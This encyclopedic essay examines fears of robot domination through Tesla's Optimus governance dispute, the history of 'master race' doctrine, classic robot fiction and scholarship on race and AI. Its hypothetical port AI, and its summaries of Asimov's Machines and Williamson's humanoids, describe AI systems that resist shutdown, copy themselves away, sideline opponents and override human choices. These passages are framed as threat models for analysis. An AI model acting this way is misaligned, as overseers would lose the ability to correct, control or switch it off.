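# Humanoid robots and the "master race" fear: domination, displacement and concentrated power in science fiction and policy

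## What is feared when robots are called a master race?

The "master race" fear about robots is that humanoid machines that outperform people at human tasks could rule people, replace them, or let a few owners rule. The phrase applies a Nazi doctrine, by analogy, to products that companies now build and hope to sell. Most of the fear's history is in science fiction, but economists, political scientists and governments also debate parts of it, and something close to it came up on a company's quarterly earnings call in October 2025.

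Tesla, the American electric car maker, is also developing a humanoid robot named Optimus. On 22 October, a shareholder asked what stood in the way of bringing Optimus to market. Elon Musk, the chief executive, talked at length about hands, forearms and the lack of an existing supply chain, then turned to his own position. According to a transcript published by Investing.com, he worried that he might build "this enormous robot army" and then lose his post. He said he wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over the army and would not feel comfortable building it otherwise.

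It isn't clear who poses the danger here. It could be the machines. Musk has often described AI as a threat to humanity, and five days later Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, explained the remark as a concern about AI. Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, reproduces a CNBC interview in which she said he wanted enough votes "so that bad things can't happen with the AI". But the passage about the army doesn't mention robots misbehaving. Safety came up earlier in the call, in a half-sentence about making sure that Optimus "is safe and everything".

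Some commentators thought Musk was the person to fear. In Electrek's openly hostile *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*, Jameson Dow argued that anyone who controls an army must be removable, because democratic government depends on it. Dow quoted Musk as worrying about "money and control", but the phrase in the transcript is "voting control", which is narrower. The technology site Futurism wondered whether "army" hinted at soldiers. Musk may have meant only "a great many", since little else on the call suggests soldiers. He spoke of robot surgeons and of robots that walk visitors to meeting rooms, and the following Monday an Optimus handed out gummy candies outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

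Musk was worried about whoever might remove him. He named ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investment funds on how to vote at shareholder meetings, and called them "corporate terrorists" whose advice the index funds follow. He did not say what a successor might do with the robots, but his worry makes sense only if they would work for the successor as readily as they had worked for him. Dow's worry about Musk also assumes that the robots would obey whoever controls them.

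### The dispute over votes

Musk held about 13 per cent of Tesla at the time. He had said publicly that he needed at least 25 per cent of the votes to stay, according to the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). On the call he put the figure in the "mid-20s", enough for influence but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

Some technology companies give their founders special shares with extra votes. Tesla had not done so before it went public, and said it could not do so afterwards. So the board offered ordinary shares, worth up to about $1 trillion, for meeting targets that included delivering a million robots. Denholm said the board would have given the votes without the money if it had found a way.

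A Bloomberg interviewer then asked her why Musk was the right person to hold 20 to 25 per cent of the votes. She answered, according to Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) of 28 October, that nobody else on the planet combines his skills in manufacturing and AI. She added that the board, too, considers "the types of evil that could be done" with new technology. She made a good case for his competence but said less about why other people should trust him, or what they could do if that trust proved misplaced. A filing against the package, carried by FinancialReports, described it as "pay for unchecked power".

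Shareholders approved the package that November. A year later Musk had earned none of its twelve instalments, though he now held 19.8 per cent of the stock, as Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* reported from the company's proxy statement. By then Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket company, had set up committees to discuss a merger, which offered him a quicker route to control because SpaceX has the special shares that Tesla lacks. A Reuters analysis, CNA's *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*, cites a Barclays estimate that Musk would own about 37 per cent of the combined company and hold 56 per cent of its votes. Meeting every target in the Tesla plan would have brought him to about 29 per cent. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Reuters that the real story is "complete control" and that the pay package distracts from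 it.

If the Barclays figure is right, the merger would take Musk well past the limit he had set himself, because the other shareholders could no longer outvote him even if he went insane. The merger may not happen, since Denholm said at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026 that the two companies had not agreed and might never do so (*Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*, 2026). The robot army does not exist yet either. Musk said at the same meeting that he expected a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the last quarter of 2027 (MarketBeat, *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, 2026).

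### Humanoid robots and embodied AI

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human shape, usually two arms and two legs, built to work in places made for people. It has to use stairs, door handles and hand tools as they are. Embodied AI is a wider term for any AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, whatever its shape.

Tesla's driverless taxis are embodied AI but look nothing like people. Musk said on the call that most of the intelligence developed for the car transfers to Optimus, and his finance chief recalled him describing the car as "a robot on wheels". Conversely, a humanoid robot may have very little AI in it. A person may be controlling it from a distance, which is called teleoperation and can be hard to tell on video from a robot acting on its own. Electrek notes that people were steering the Optimus robots at one of Tesla's showcase events.

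Humanoid robots attract a good deal of fear that would apply equally to a drone, a driverless truck or a program with no body. The human shape mainly lets a robot use buildings, vehicles and tools that people designed for their own bodies, which could be worth a lot. Musk's commercial case for Optimus is that AI can raise human productivity only so far, whereas "there is not really a limit to AI that is embodied".

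### Where the phrase comes from

"Master race" translates the German *Herrenrasse*. The theory behind it is biologically false and older than the Nazi party. Arthur de Gobineau, a French diplomat, ranked the races in his *Essay on the Inequality of the Human Races* (1853–1855) and put a supposed "Aryan" race at the top. Houston Stewart Chamberlain, an Englishman who made his career in the German-speaking world, recast the ranking in Germanic and antisemitic terms in *The Foundations of the Nineteenth Century* (1899). The Nazi regime made such ideas state doctrine, wrote them into law, and during the Second World War used them to justify the murder of Europe's Jews and the conquest and enslavement of peoples in the east.

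The doctrine of a master race holds that one group is superior and that its superiority entitles it to rule. Thomas Jefferson rejected the step from superiority to rule in an 1809 letter to the French bishop Henri Grégoire, arguing that Isaac Newton's greater understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. Jefferson is an awkward source for this argument because he enslaved people all his adult life, but the logic is sound. A right to rule can also be claimed without any appeal to superiority. Hereditary kings claimed their thrones by birth, so an heir's intelligence did not affect his title.

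People can test whether robots are better than humans at a particular task, and machines will be better at some. Pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago without gaining authority over anyone. Whether greater ability entitles a robot to rule is a moral question that no test of skill can settle. People do give others authority because of their ability, as when a board picks a chief executive, and this does little harm as long as somebody can take the authority back.

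Actual power is different from both superiority and the right to rule. An army can hold a city without any right to be there and without being better than its inhabitants at anything except fighting. Similarly, a robot would not rule people just because it outperformed them at most jobs, and even one that was mediocre at most jobs might help someone else rule them.

### Three versions of the fear

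The fear of a robot master race takes at least three forms, depending on who would end up holding power. In *rule by machines*, the machines hold it for their own purposes, as they do after the uprising in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". In *rule through machines*, a person, company or state holds it by using obedient machines. In *loss of leverage*, people lose their influence without any conquest, because those in charge no longer need their work, taxes or cooperation.

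| | Rule by machines | Rule through machines | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | The machines | Whoever commands the machines | Mostly those who own the machines or can tax them |
| Must the machine want anything? | Yes, at least in the thin sense of pursuing an aim against correction | No; obedience is what makes it work | No |
| Does it need a human shape? | No | No, though the shape helps inside buildings and vehicles | No, though the shape brings more manual jobs within reach |
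| What would count for it? | Systems that resist shutdown, deceive their overseers or gather resources nobody granted them | Robots able to coerce people, under one command that no court or vote can remove | A falling share of national income going to workers; strikes that stop nothing |
| What would count against it? | Systems that stay correctable as they grow more capable | Divided command, and human staff who can still refuse an order | Wages and bargaining power that hold up as machines spread; widely shared ownership |

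"Wanting" in the table does not imply consciousness. In a hypothetical case, a port puts one AI system in charge of its cranes, trucks and gates, with instructions to keep the cargo moving. Inspections slow the cargo, so the system postpones them and later stops issuing passes to the inspectors. By the time the managers try to switch it off, it has copied its control software to a supplier's computers, and the whole region's food comes through the port. Nobody told the system to seize control, but keeping control of the port helped it follow its instructions. This is rule by machines on a small scale, without any humanoid robots.

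An example of rule through machines would be a provincial governor who loses an election and refuses to leave office. Crowds fill the main square. Ten years earlier, the police chief might have refused to clear it, and half the officers might have gone home. This governor has two thousand police robots whose software accepts orders from his office regardless of the election result, and they clear the square by evening.

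Loss of leverage is slower and harder to see. For example, the owner of a cannery that supports a town could replace most of its workers with robots over six years, letting them go on decent terms. If the few who remained went on strike, the line would keep running. The council would depend on the company's taxes instead of local wages, so it would sell the school playing field if the company asked for it. Residents would have lost their leverage even though elections took place on schedule and nobody had broken a law.

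On the same earnings call, Musk described the economic half of this last story as good news. He thought Optimus might do five times as much in a year as a person, because it could work around the clock. He called it an "infinite money glitch" that would end poverty and make work optional. Someone can accept that whole forecast and still fear the loss of leverage, because workers would no longer be needed, and being needed is a large part of how people without wealth get others to listen to them.

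### Why the versions need separate verdicts

The governor's and cannery stories would be just as worrying if robots had no ambitions. A common reply to these fears is that a robot is an appliance and only films give it a lust for power. If that is completely true, the port story becomes much less convincing, since it needs a system that pursues its aim against the people in charge. But the governor's story depends on robots without ambitions, because a robot with views of its own might have refused to clear the square. The cannery's town would also be no better off if the robots there had no ambitions.

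Evidence about what robots can physically do matters more for some versions of the fear than for others. If humanoid hands stay clumsy for another twenty years, the cannery workers probably keep some of their bargaining power, at least in jobs that software alone cannot do. Clumsy hands would not limit the port's cranes, which work without them.

Remedies can also work against each other. Denholm argued, in effect, that giving Musk more votes would let one capable person with firm control stop bad things from happening with the AI. If she is right about him, this lowers the risk from the machines but raises the risk from their owner. Spreading control over many companies has the opposite drawback, because one careless company could release a system that nobody can correct. Neither arrangement does much for the cannery town, where the problem persists even though the robots are safe and the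 owner obeys the law.

These versions of the fear are connected, even though each can be judged separately. If workers can still shut down the province's railways and power stations, they can resist the governor after he clears the square. If robots run those as well, displacement has already removed some of the resistance he would face.

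## What did science fiction say would happen?

A story has to describe who builds the robots, who pays for them and how control changes hands, even though it cannot show what real robots will do. A general fear can leave those details out. The best-known stories written between 1863 and 1968 fill them in very differently, and in several of them owners, customers and governments do much of the damage before any machine disobeys.

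### Samuel Butler's successors and limbs

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, "Darwin Among the Machines" (reprinted in Project Gutenberg's *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his early journalism), applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler treated the lever as the common ancestor of all machines and the steamship as a late descendant. In his account, machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are selected by nature. Engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, so he concluded that people were "creating our own successors".

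Butler's machines take over without a fight. They need people to fuel them, repair them and build the next generation, so he expected them to keep people alive and treat them about as well as people treat horses and dogs. More and more workers would spend their lives tending machinery, until the machines held "the real supremacy over the world". He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that anyone who called this impossible was admitting that people were already in servitude.

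Butler noticed that people could lose control of machines that have no ambitions, by depending on them so heavily that they can no longer switch them off. Much of his letter is a joke, and he also claims in it that the human taste for meat has made animals happier. *Darwin Among the Machines*, an article in *The Press* preserved by Papers Past, traces his novel *Erewhon* (1872) to the letter. In the novel, the Erewhonians have followed his advice and scrapped all machinery less than 271 years old.

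In 1865 Butler answered himself in the same newspaper with "Lucubratio Ebria", where he called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph. He now argued that a machine, whether an umbrella or a railway train, was an extra limb for a person. But these limbs cost money, and Butler thought the physical difference between rich and poor had become far greater than any difference between races. He called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen, because a rich man could attach "a whole army of limbs" to his will.

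Butler was careful to say that a man with a thousand horsepower was no better than a man with one, only "more highly organised". The rich men in his article use their mechanical limbs for nothing worse than travelling and gaining respect. Still, the 1865 article shifted the worry from the machines to their owners more than half a century before anyone used the word "robot".

### *R.U.R.* and the market for robots

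Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in the English stage version of 1923, opens in a sales office, where the general manager, Harry Domin, is dictating replies to customers who have ordered robots by the thousand. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. These robots have flesh, which the factory mixes in troughs, and they look so human that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes the robot typist for a woman and then mistakes the managers for robots.

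Old Rossum, the inventor, wanted to make a real man to prove that God was unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, saw a business in it. He decided that the best worker was the cheapest one, so he left out whatever did not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a robot that cost $10,000 fifteen years earlier now costs $150, clothes included. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. Busman, the business manager, says that factories that don't buy robots will "go pop like chestnuts". When Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, Domin, the general manager, agrees. But he predicts that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing, poverty will be over and people will live only to perfect themselves, a forecast similar to one Tesla's shareholders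 heard in 2025.

Domin, a human manager in *R.U.R.*, the play that gave robots their name, dreams of a master race made up of humans. He seems sincere. On what he expects to be his last day alive, he insists that he never worked for the dividends and says he wanted to turn all of mankind into "an aristocracy nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". When Alquist asks whether he means a superman, he says yes.

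By the second act, ten years later, the plan has gone badly, even though most robots have obeyed orders. American workers smashed robots, and people gave the robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then used robots as soldiers in many wars. A week-old newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory, and Helena assumes their commander ordered the killings. In Madrid, robot infantry has fired on a crowd rebelling against the government, killing and wounding nine thousand people. These events repeat the story of the governor and his police robots on a much larger scale, before the robots themselves revolt.

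People have also stopped having children. Gall, who runs the company's physiological department, can only suggest that so many robots are making people superfluous. This makes no biological sense, and Čapek probably meant it as a symbol. Gall's explanation of why nobody stops the factory is more believable. He says the universities have petitioned for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more for their armies, and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". Nobody demands a complete halt, because the public finds robots convenient and would stone anyone who did.

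Radius, the company's librarian, leads the revolt on the island. Gall has given him a better brain than the other robots. Radius smashes some statues and refuses to work for people who "do nothing but talk". He tells Helena that he doesn't want a master and wants to be master over others. She offers to put him in charge of robots. "I want to be master over people," he answers. Under its rules, the factory would send him to the stamping mill, where it destroys faulty robots, but Helena writes a note that saves him.

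The managers disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly their "irritability", and Helena admits that she asked him to, hoping that robots would not hate people if they were more human. Busman calculates that Gall changed only about one robot in a million and blames the number of robots. He says the management could not have limited it: "It's the demand that controls the output." Both explanations have some merit. Radius may want power because of Gall's experiment, but he could take it only because customers had bought millions of robots and taught them to shoot.

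Domin's remedy is to make robots hate one another. Before he learns that the revolt has succeeded, he plans a factory in every country, each producing "National Robots" of a different colour and language. He expects that, with a little encouragement, "every Robot will hate every other Robot of a different factory mark", and that this will keep humanity safe. The plan might well prevent a worldwide robot revolt, but it would also give each government a robot army already taught racial hatred.

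The managers can bargain only with the formula for making robots, which the robots lack, but Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory. Busman tries to bargain with half a billion in cash and dies on the company's electric fence. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom the robot Radius spares because he works with his hands. A year later, the robots have nine million spindles running and nowhere left to put what they make. Eight million robots have died, and the rest cannot build replacements. Butler had expected people to be safe because machines would need them as builders, but Čapek's robots discover this need only after killing the people who could have built more robots.

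Alquist asks the robots why they did it. "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," Radius replies, and tells him to read history. The play ends more hopefully, when two robots fall in love and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

### Newts with explosives

Čapek's *The War with the Newts* (1936) replaces the robots with intelligent salamanders. A sea captain finds them off Sumatra and gives them knives to defend themselves against sharks. *Before the Flood*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes their hands as "devilishly skilled at retrieving pearls". After the captain dies, a business syndicate sells the newts around the world as cheap underwater labour. Governments arm them to guard their coasts, and the newts then run out of shallow water to live in.

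Their leader, the Chief Salamander, announces by radio that the salamanders will have to break up the continents to make more coastline. He sounds almost apologetic as he thanks people for the explosives, asks them to "collaborate with us in the demolition of your world" and plays dance music. He tells them, correctly, "We are here because you wanted us." Even after this, every state finds a reason to continue supplying him.

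Only Britain stops all deliveries to the newts, so they sink its ships and blockade its ports. When the British try to build a hundred thousand aircraft to bring in food, other European governments object that this would upset the balance of power. They sell Britain bread at ten shillings a loaf instead. At a peace conference in Vaduz, chosen because newts cannot reach the Alps, the delegates refuse to recognise the newts as a military power because each country would then have to treat its own newts as subjects of a foreign state. But without recognition nobody can declare war on them, and collective action becomes impossible. Britain proposes that everyone at least stop selling them weapons, but the conference refuses, partly because seafaring nations wish to stay on good terms with "residents of the sea".

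When the newts' own delegation arrives by train, three human lawyers step out. The diplomats are relieved, since human beings are easier to deal with. One lawyer demands the lowlands of the Punjab from Britain as compensation, and another offers to buy part of south-western France. Robots revolting all at once seems far-fetched, but governments that fear their neighbours more than a shared danger are easy to find in history, and this makes the novel's politics more convincing than those of *R.U.R.*

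Čapek published the book three years after Hitler came to power, and one chapter, "The Northern Newt", deals directly with the idea of a master race. A German researcher finds that newts in the Baltic are paler than others, walk more upright and have longer, narrower skulls. The German press declares them a nobler race, dismisses Mediterranean newts as degenerate, and argues that Germany needs more territory because noble newts need more coast. The researcher picks whichever measurements favour the local newts, and the newspapers use them to claim other people's land, though the newts themselves have claimed nothing.

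In the last chapter the author argues with himself about whether he can save humanity, and reveals that the Chief Salamander is really a man named Andreas Schultze, who was a sergeant-major in the World War. Hitler, a former corporal, is the obvious target. If readers take this literally, the newts are the instrument of a human dictator who has found a more obedient people than his own. The only way out the author can think of, as History Today summarises it, is that the victorious newts would probably split into rival factions and fight until none were left, and the surviving people could start again. Domin had much the same hope for his National Robots, except that here it comes true after the continents have gone.

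### Care that nobody can refuse

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which has no revolt or dictator, follows Underhill, a seller of household robots in a small American town. A rival opens nearby with far better machines, which call themselves humanoids. They will do any work without pay for people who sign over their property, and their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

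The humanoids put guarding people ahead of obeying them. They stop people driving cars, using sharp tools or taking up hobbies in which they might hurt themselves, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. Because they count unhappiness as a harm, they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, confesses that he invented them on a distant planet to end war. He tries and fails to destroy the central machine that controls them. After they operate on him, he wakes up cheerful and believes he imagined the whole thing. Underhill assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy and sits with folded hands, because they have left him nothing to do.

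The humanoids follow Sledge's instructions faithfully. He had protected the central machine against human interference so that nobody could turn his robots into weapons, and the same protection prevents him from correcting his mistake. In stopping people from using the machines to rule, he let the machines themselves take over. No person or group profits from the property that people sign over. The story is a good test of whether obedience and kindness are enough to make a robot safe. I think its case against that idea fails only if somebody can show how the owner of such a machine could still refuse it.

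### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", and argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots just as they put hilts on knives. His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
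2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Because the law against harming people comes before the law requiring obedience, a general could not use these robots as soldiers, and the governor could not use them to clear his square. But the clause that forbids robots to let people come to harm by doing nothing is close to the rule that Williamson's humanoids take to an extreme, and none of the laws protects anybody's job.

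In "Evidence" (1946), a lawyer named Stephen Byerley runs for mayor. Nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep, and a rival politician spreads the rumour that he is a robot. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, points out that his good behaviour proves nothing, because a robot that follows the Three Laws acts just like a very decent man. Byerley convinces the voters he is human by punching a heckler, since the First Law forbids robots to harm humans, and he wins the election. Calvin later remarks that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was a robot too. She doesn't mind, and thinks a robot would make the best possible official because it could not be cruel or corrupt. The voters think they have elected a man, so they never get to decide whether they agree with her.

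In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley is now in charge of the whole world, and four huge computers, the Machines, run the economy. They don't look human. When small problems appear, such as a steelworks producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule, Byerley suspects sabotage by people who oppose the Machines. Calvin works out that the Machines are making these mistakes deliberately so that their opponents lose jobs and influence. They have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves in order to protect humanity. Like the AI system in the port, they hold on to control because it helps them do their job.

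Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it didn't understand. Her answer is weaker than she thinks, because people could at least argue about those forces and sometimes change them, while nobody in the story can check the Machines' calculations or vote them out.

Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* (1954) is about robots taking people's jobs. Elijah Baley, a detective in an overcrowded future New York, has just seen a robot replace a young colleague. A person's rank determines their food and housing, so losing a job can mean losing almost everything. When a shoe shop uses robot clerks, a crowd comes close to rioting. The Spacers, the rich descendants of emigrants to other planets, are pushing Earth to adopt robots and have the military strength to insist. Some of them hope that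 displaced workers will become desperate enough to emigrate too. Baley gradually comes to trust his robot partner, R. Daneel Olivaw, and Asimov clearly wants readers to do the same. But the workers object to losing their jobs, which would happen even if every robot were as trustworthy as Daneel.

### Dick's fugitives

In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), humans dominate the androids. After a nuclear war, the authorities encourage people to leave a poisoned Earth by giving each emigrant an android servant. A television advertisement approvingly compares the arrangement to the American South before the Civil War. Some androids kill their owners and flee to Earth, where the law forbids them to live. They pass as human, and one sings in the San Francisco opera. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter, earns $1,000 for each android he kills.

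Deckard identifies them with a test that measures involuntary reactions to cruelty, on the theory that androids lack empathy. The test is becoming less reliable because the manufacturer, the Rosen Association, keeps making its androids more human. Its head, Eldon Rosen, says that colonists wanted them that way, and that a competitor would have built them if his company had not. Busman gave much the same excuse in *R.U.R.*

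The androids in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) can be cruel, and one of them cuts the legs off a spider out of curiosity, but they have no plan to rule anyone. They want to stay alive and escape servitude. Power remains with the company that makes them, the owners who use them and the police who hunt them. Dick makes the parallel with slavery plain, and scholars have written a good deal about it.

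### Who holds power in each story

| Work | Who makes or supplies them, and who gains | How power passes | Who holds it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) | Engineers; everyone enjoys the benefits | People become too dependent to stop | The machines |
| "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865) | Inventors; mostly the rich gain | The rich can buy more "limbs" | Rich people |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | A company; its shareholders, employers and governments gain | Workers lose their jobs, states arm robots, robots revolt | The robots, briefly |
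| *The War with the Newts* (1936) | A syndicate; businesses and rival states gain | States keep supplying the newts with weapons | The newts, or the man who leads them |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | An inventor who wants peace; no owner gains | The humanoids forbid anything harmful | The humanoids |
| "Evidence" (1946) | Possibly Byerley's own household; the city gains | An election | Possibly a robot |
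| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Governments and industry; most people gain | The Machines quietly sideline their opponents | The Machines |
| *The Caves of Steel* (1954) | Spacers press Earth to adopt robots | Robots take jobs, and people lose rank | The Spacers |
| *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) | A company; it and the colonists gain | It doesn't; servants escape one by one | People |

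*Rule by machines* is the most common ending, but it results from an uprising only in the two Čapek works. Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines rule because people told them to prevent harm. They are included here because they keep pursuing that aim when people try to correct them.

*Rule through machines* takes the form of wealth in Butler's 1865 article and of armies in *R.U.R.* It may also be what happens in *War with the Newts*, if Schultze, a human, is in charge of the newts. *Loss of leverage* is the economic background of *The Caves of Steel*, and in *R.U.R.* it comes first and makes the rest possible. Workers who had lost their factory jobs could no longer stop production by striking, so they smashed robots, which gave others a reason to arm the robots.

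### What later films kept and dropped

The early film closest to this political tradition is Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927). The ruler of a divided city wants to use a robot against his workers, so he has its inventor give it the face of Maria, a woman they trust, to discredit her. He does not foresee what the inventor will do with the robot, which incites a riot that nearly drowns the workers' children.

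*The Terminator* (1984) kept the uprising and the human shape but dropped most of the economics. Skynet, a defence computer, decides to exterminate humanity and later sends killers that look like people. Only a few lines of dialogue mention that the military trusted the computer with its weapons. The film doesn't show anyone losing a job to it or shareholders voting against slowing down. *Blade Runner* (1982), which Ridley Scott adapted from Dick's novel, kept much more of the economics. Its androids are still runaway slaves, and one of them kills the head of the company that made him.

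The film *I, Robot* (2004) borrowed Asimov's Laws and the central idea of "The Evitable Conflict", a computer that decides to protect humanity from itself. In Asimov's story, the Machines keep control by moving a few people to worse jobs, and the characters don't understand what is happening until Susan Calvin tells them. That would be hard to film. The film instead has humanoid robots order people indoors and fight them in the streets, so the audience can see at once that something has gone wrong.

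Other films kept the robots' human owners in the story. In *Elysium* (2013), robot police control the poor on Earth while the rich live on a space station, and the hero works in the factory that builds the robots. *WALL-E* (2008) is closer to Williamson. Robots look after the passengers of a spaceship so thoroughly that they have almost forgotten how to walk, and the autopilot refuses to take them home because it is following an order given some seven centuries earlier by the head of the company that owned the ship.

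## Why are human-like machines feared, and why in terms of race?

The robots in these stories usually start out as servants, and people fear that they will become masters. People don't fear that other dangerous inventions will rule them or look down on them, even nuclear reactors, which can kill far more people than a mechanical typist can. The language of masters, slaves and superior races comes from how people have treated one another, and several scholars argue that much of the fear does too.

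### Intelligence as a licence to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave traces the fear to the habit of ranking people by intelligence. He starts with Plato, whose proposal that philosophers should govern was radical at the time. Aristotle turned it into a defence of the existing social order, claiming that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature and better off with a master.

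For most of the next two thousand years European rulers had little use for this argument, because they claimed their thrones from God or their fathers. Cave thinks it came back from the seventeenth century onwards, when republicans were attacking hereditary rule and Europeans wanted a justification for taking other people's land. They argued that the people who lived there were less intelligent and could not govern themselves, so conquest could be presented as almost a benefit to them. Europeans then took the guns and ships they conquered with as proof of their superior intelligence. Even Jefferson, who denied that Newton's superior understanding made him lord over others, wanted a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents.

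Later scientists tried to put numbers on the ranking. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary and determined how well people did in life. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special teaching, and a group of American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a scale for ranking everyone. They arranged for the US army to test 1.75 million people during the First World War. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book to put the "Nordic race group" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws, which kept many eastern and central European Jews out of the United States as Nazism took hold.

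Cave uses this history to explain the fear. He argues that people who grew up believing the cleverest are natural masters will expect a cleverer machine to treat them as colonisers treated everyone else. H. G. Wells had made the same connection with Martians in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where he reminds readers, before they judge the invaders, of what Europeans did to the Tasmanians. In an earlier essay, *Intelligence* (2017), Cave wrote that anyone used to seeing the top places go to the brainiest should expect bigger-brained robots to send them "to the bottom of the heap". He thinks this is most awkward for those now at the top, who must either give up their position to the machines or stop believing that intelligence earned it.

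His account fits some of the fiction better than the rest. Byerley's Machines take charge because they can calculate what is good for humanity, but Butler's steam engines are not intelligent, and Čapek's robots win because there are millions of them and people have given them guns. People have also feared armed invaders without thinking their attackers more intelligent.

If Cave is right, the people who have gained most from the ranking ought to be the most afraid. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, belong to "affluent white men". But affluent white men have the loudest voices on most subjects, so this is weak evidence that they are the most afraid. There is also some evidence from outside the West. Hiroko Kamide and colleagues collected comments from 900 Japanese people who had watched videos of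 human-like robots in everyday situations. *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions* (Ferrari et al., 2016) reports that many of them feared that someone would use the robots for evil or that the robots would threaten human identity. So the fear is not limited to Europe and its former colonies, but Japan is an imperfect test of Cave's argument because it also once had an empire and a racial doctrine.

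Even if Cave is completely right about the origin of the fear, clever machines could still be dangerous. But if people would have feared them whether or not they were dangerous, their fear is no evidence of danger. That evidence has to come from examining the machines and the people who control them.

Two academics took opposite sides on this in the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots, said that the fear reflects people's fear of each other more than anything technical in the machines, and that no robots have risen up yet. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer, thought it reasonable to worry about a time when robots become more intelligent than humans and design robots better than themselves. Both could be right, because Richardson was explaining why people are afraid, while Wolpert was considering whether they should be.

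Cave does not claim to have refuted Wolpert's worry, and he takes no position on the science of intelligence. His history is a stronger argument against the idea that a more intelligent machine would *deserve* to rule. It also draws attention to the machine's owners. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, calls the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up". On that reading, people imagine ruthless machines because they have met ruthless companies, and such a company would be frightening even if its machines were obedient.

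### Why the robots are usually white

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal went on to ask what the imagined masters look like. When they searched Google's images for "artificial intelligence robot" in April 2020, most of the results were figures in white plastic or with European features. White actors play the Terminator, the runaway androids of *Blade Runner* and Ava, the robot who outwits two men in *Ex Machina* (2014). Cave and Dihal could name only one Hispanic Hollywood robot, Bender from the cartoon *Futurama*, and a white actor voices him.

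White designers and film-makers may make robots white because they copy themselves without noticing, but Cave and Dihal don't think this is enough of an explanation, because the same industry has often made its aliens look like other races. Ming the Merciless, the emperor who threatens Earth in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature. Cave and Dihal suggest that white audiences associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so when they imagine losing to a superior being, they picture an improved version of themselves. They also suggest that white robot servants appeal to white households that want to be waited on without meeting the people of colour who often do that work now.

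These last two suggestions are hard to test together because almost any white robot seems to fit at least one of them. A robot that conquers people supports the link between whiteness and power, while one that does housework supports the wish for a white servant. Colour is also weaker evidence than faces, since manufacturers make refrigerators and hospital scanners white too.

Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected to Cave and Dihal's paper, arguing that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. That may be true of the software, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture it. Shelley Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) made a more useful criticism, asking for more attention to gender and to the many ways whiteness is portrayed. In *Ex Machina*, for example, the robot Kyoko looks East Asian and serves dinner in silence, and only the white robot,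 Ava, talks and escapes.

Cave and Dihal describe several experiments that show people see race in robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured photographs of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of Black and white people, and asked participants what race it was. Between 53 and 70 per cent named the race that matched the colour, while only 7 to 20 per cent chose "does not apply".

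Bartneck's team, and later Addison's, then used a video game in which players shot armed figures and spared unarmed ones. In earlier studies, players had shot armed Black men more quickly than armed white men. Players showed the same bias when robots replaced the men. Strait's team compared online comments on videos of three female androids, robots built to pass as human. The Black and East Asian androids attracted more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one.

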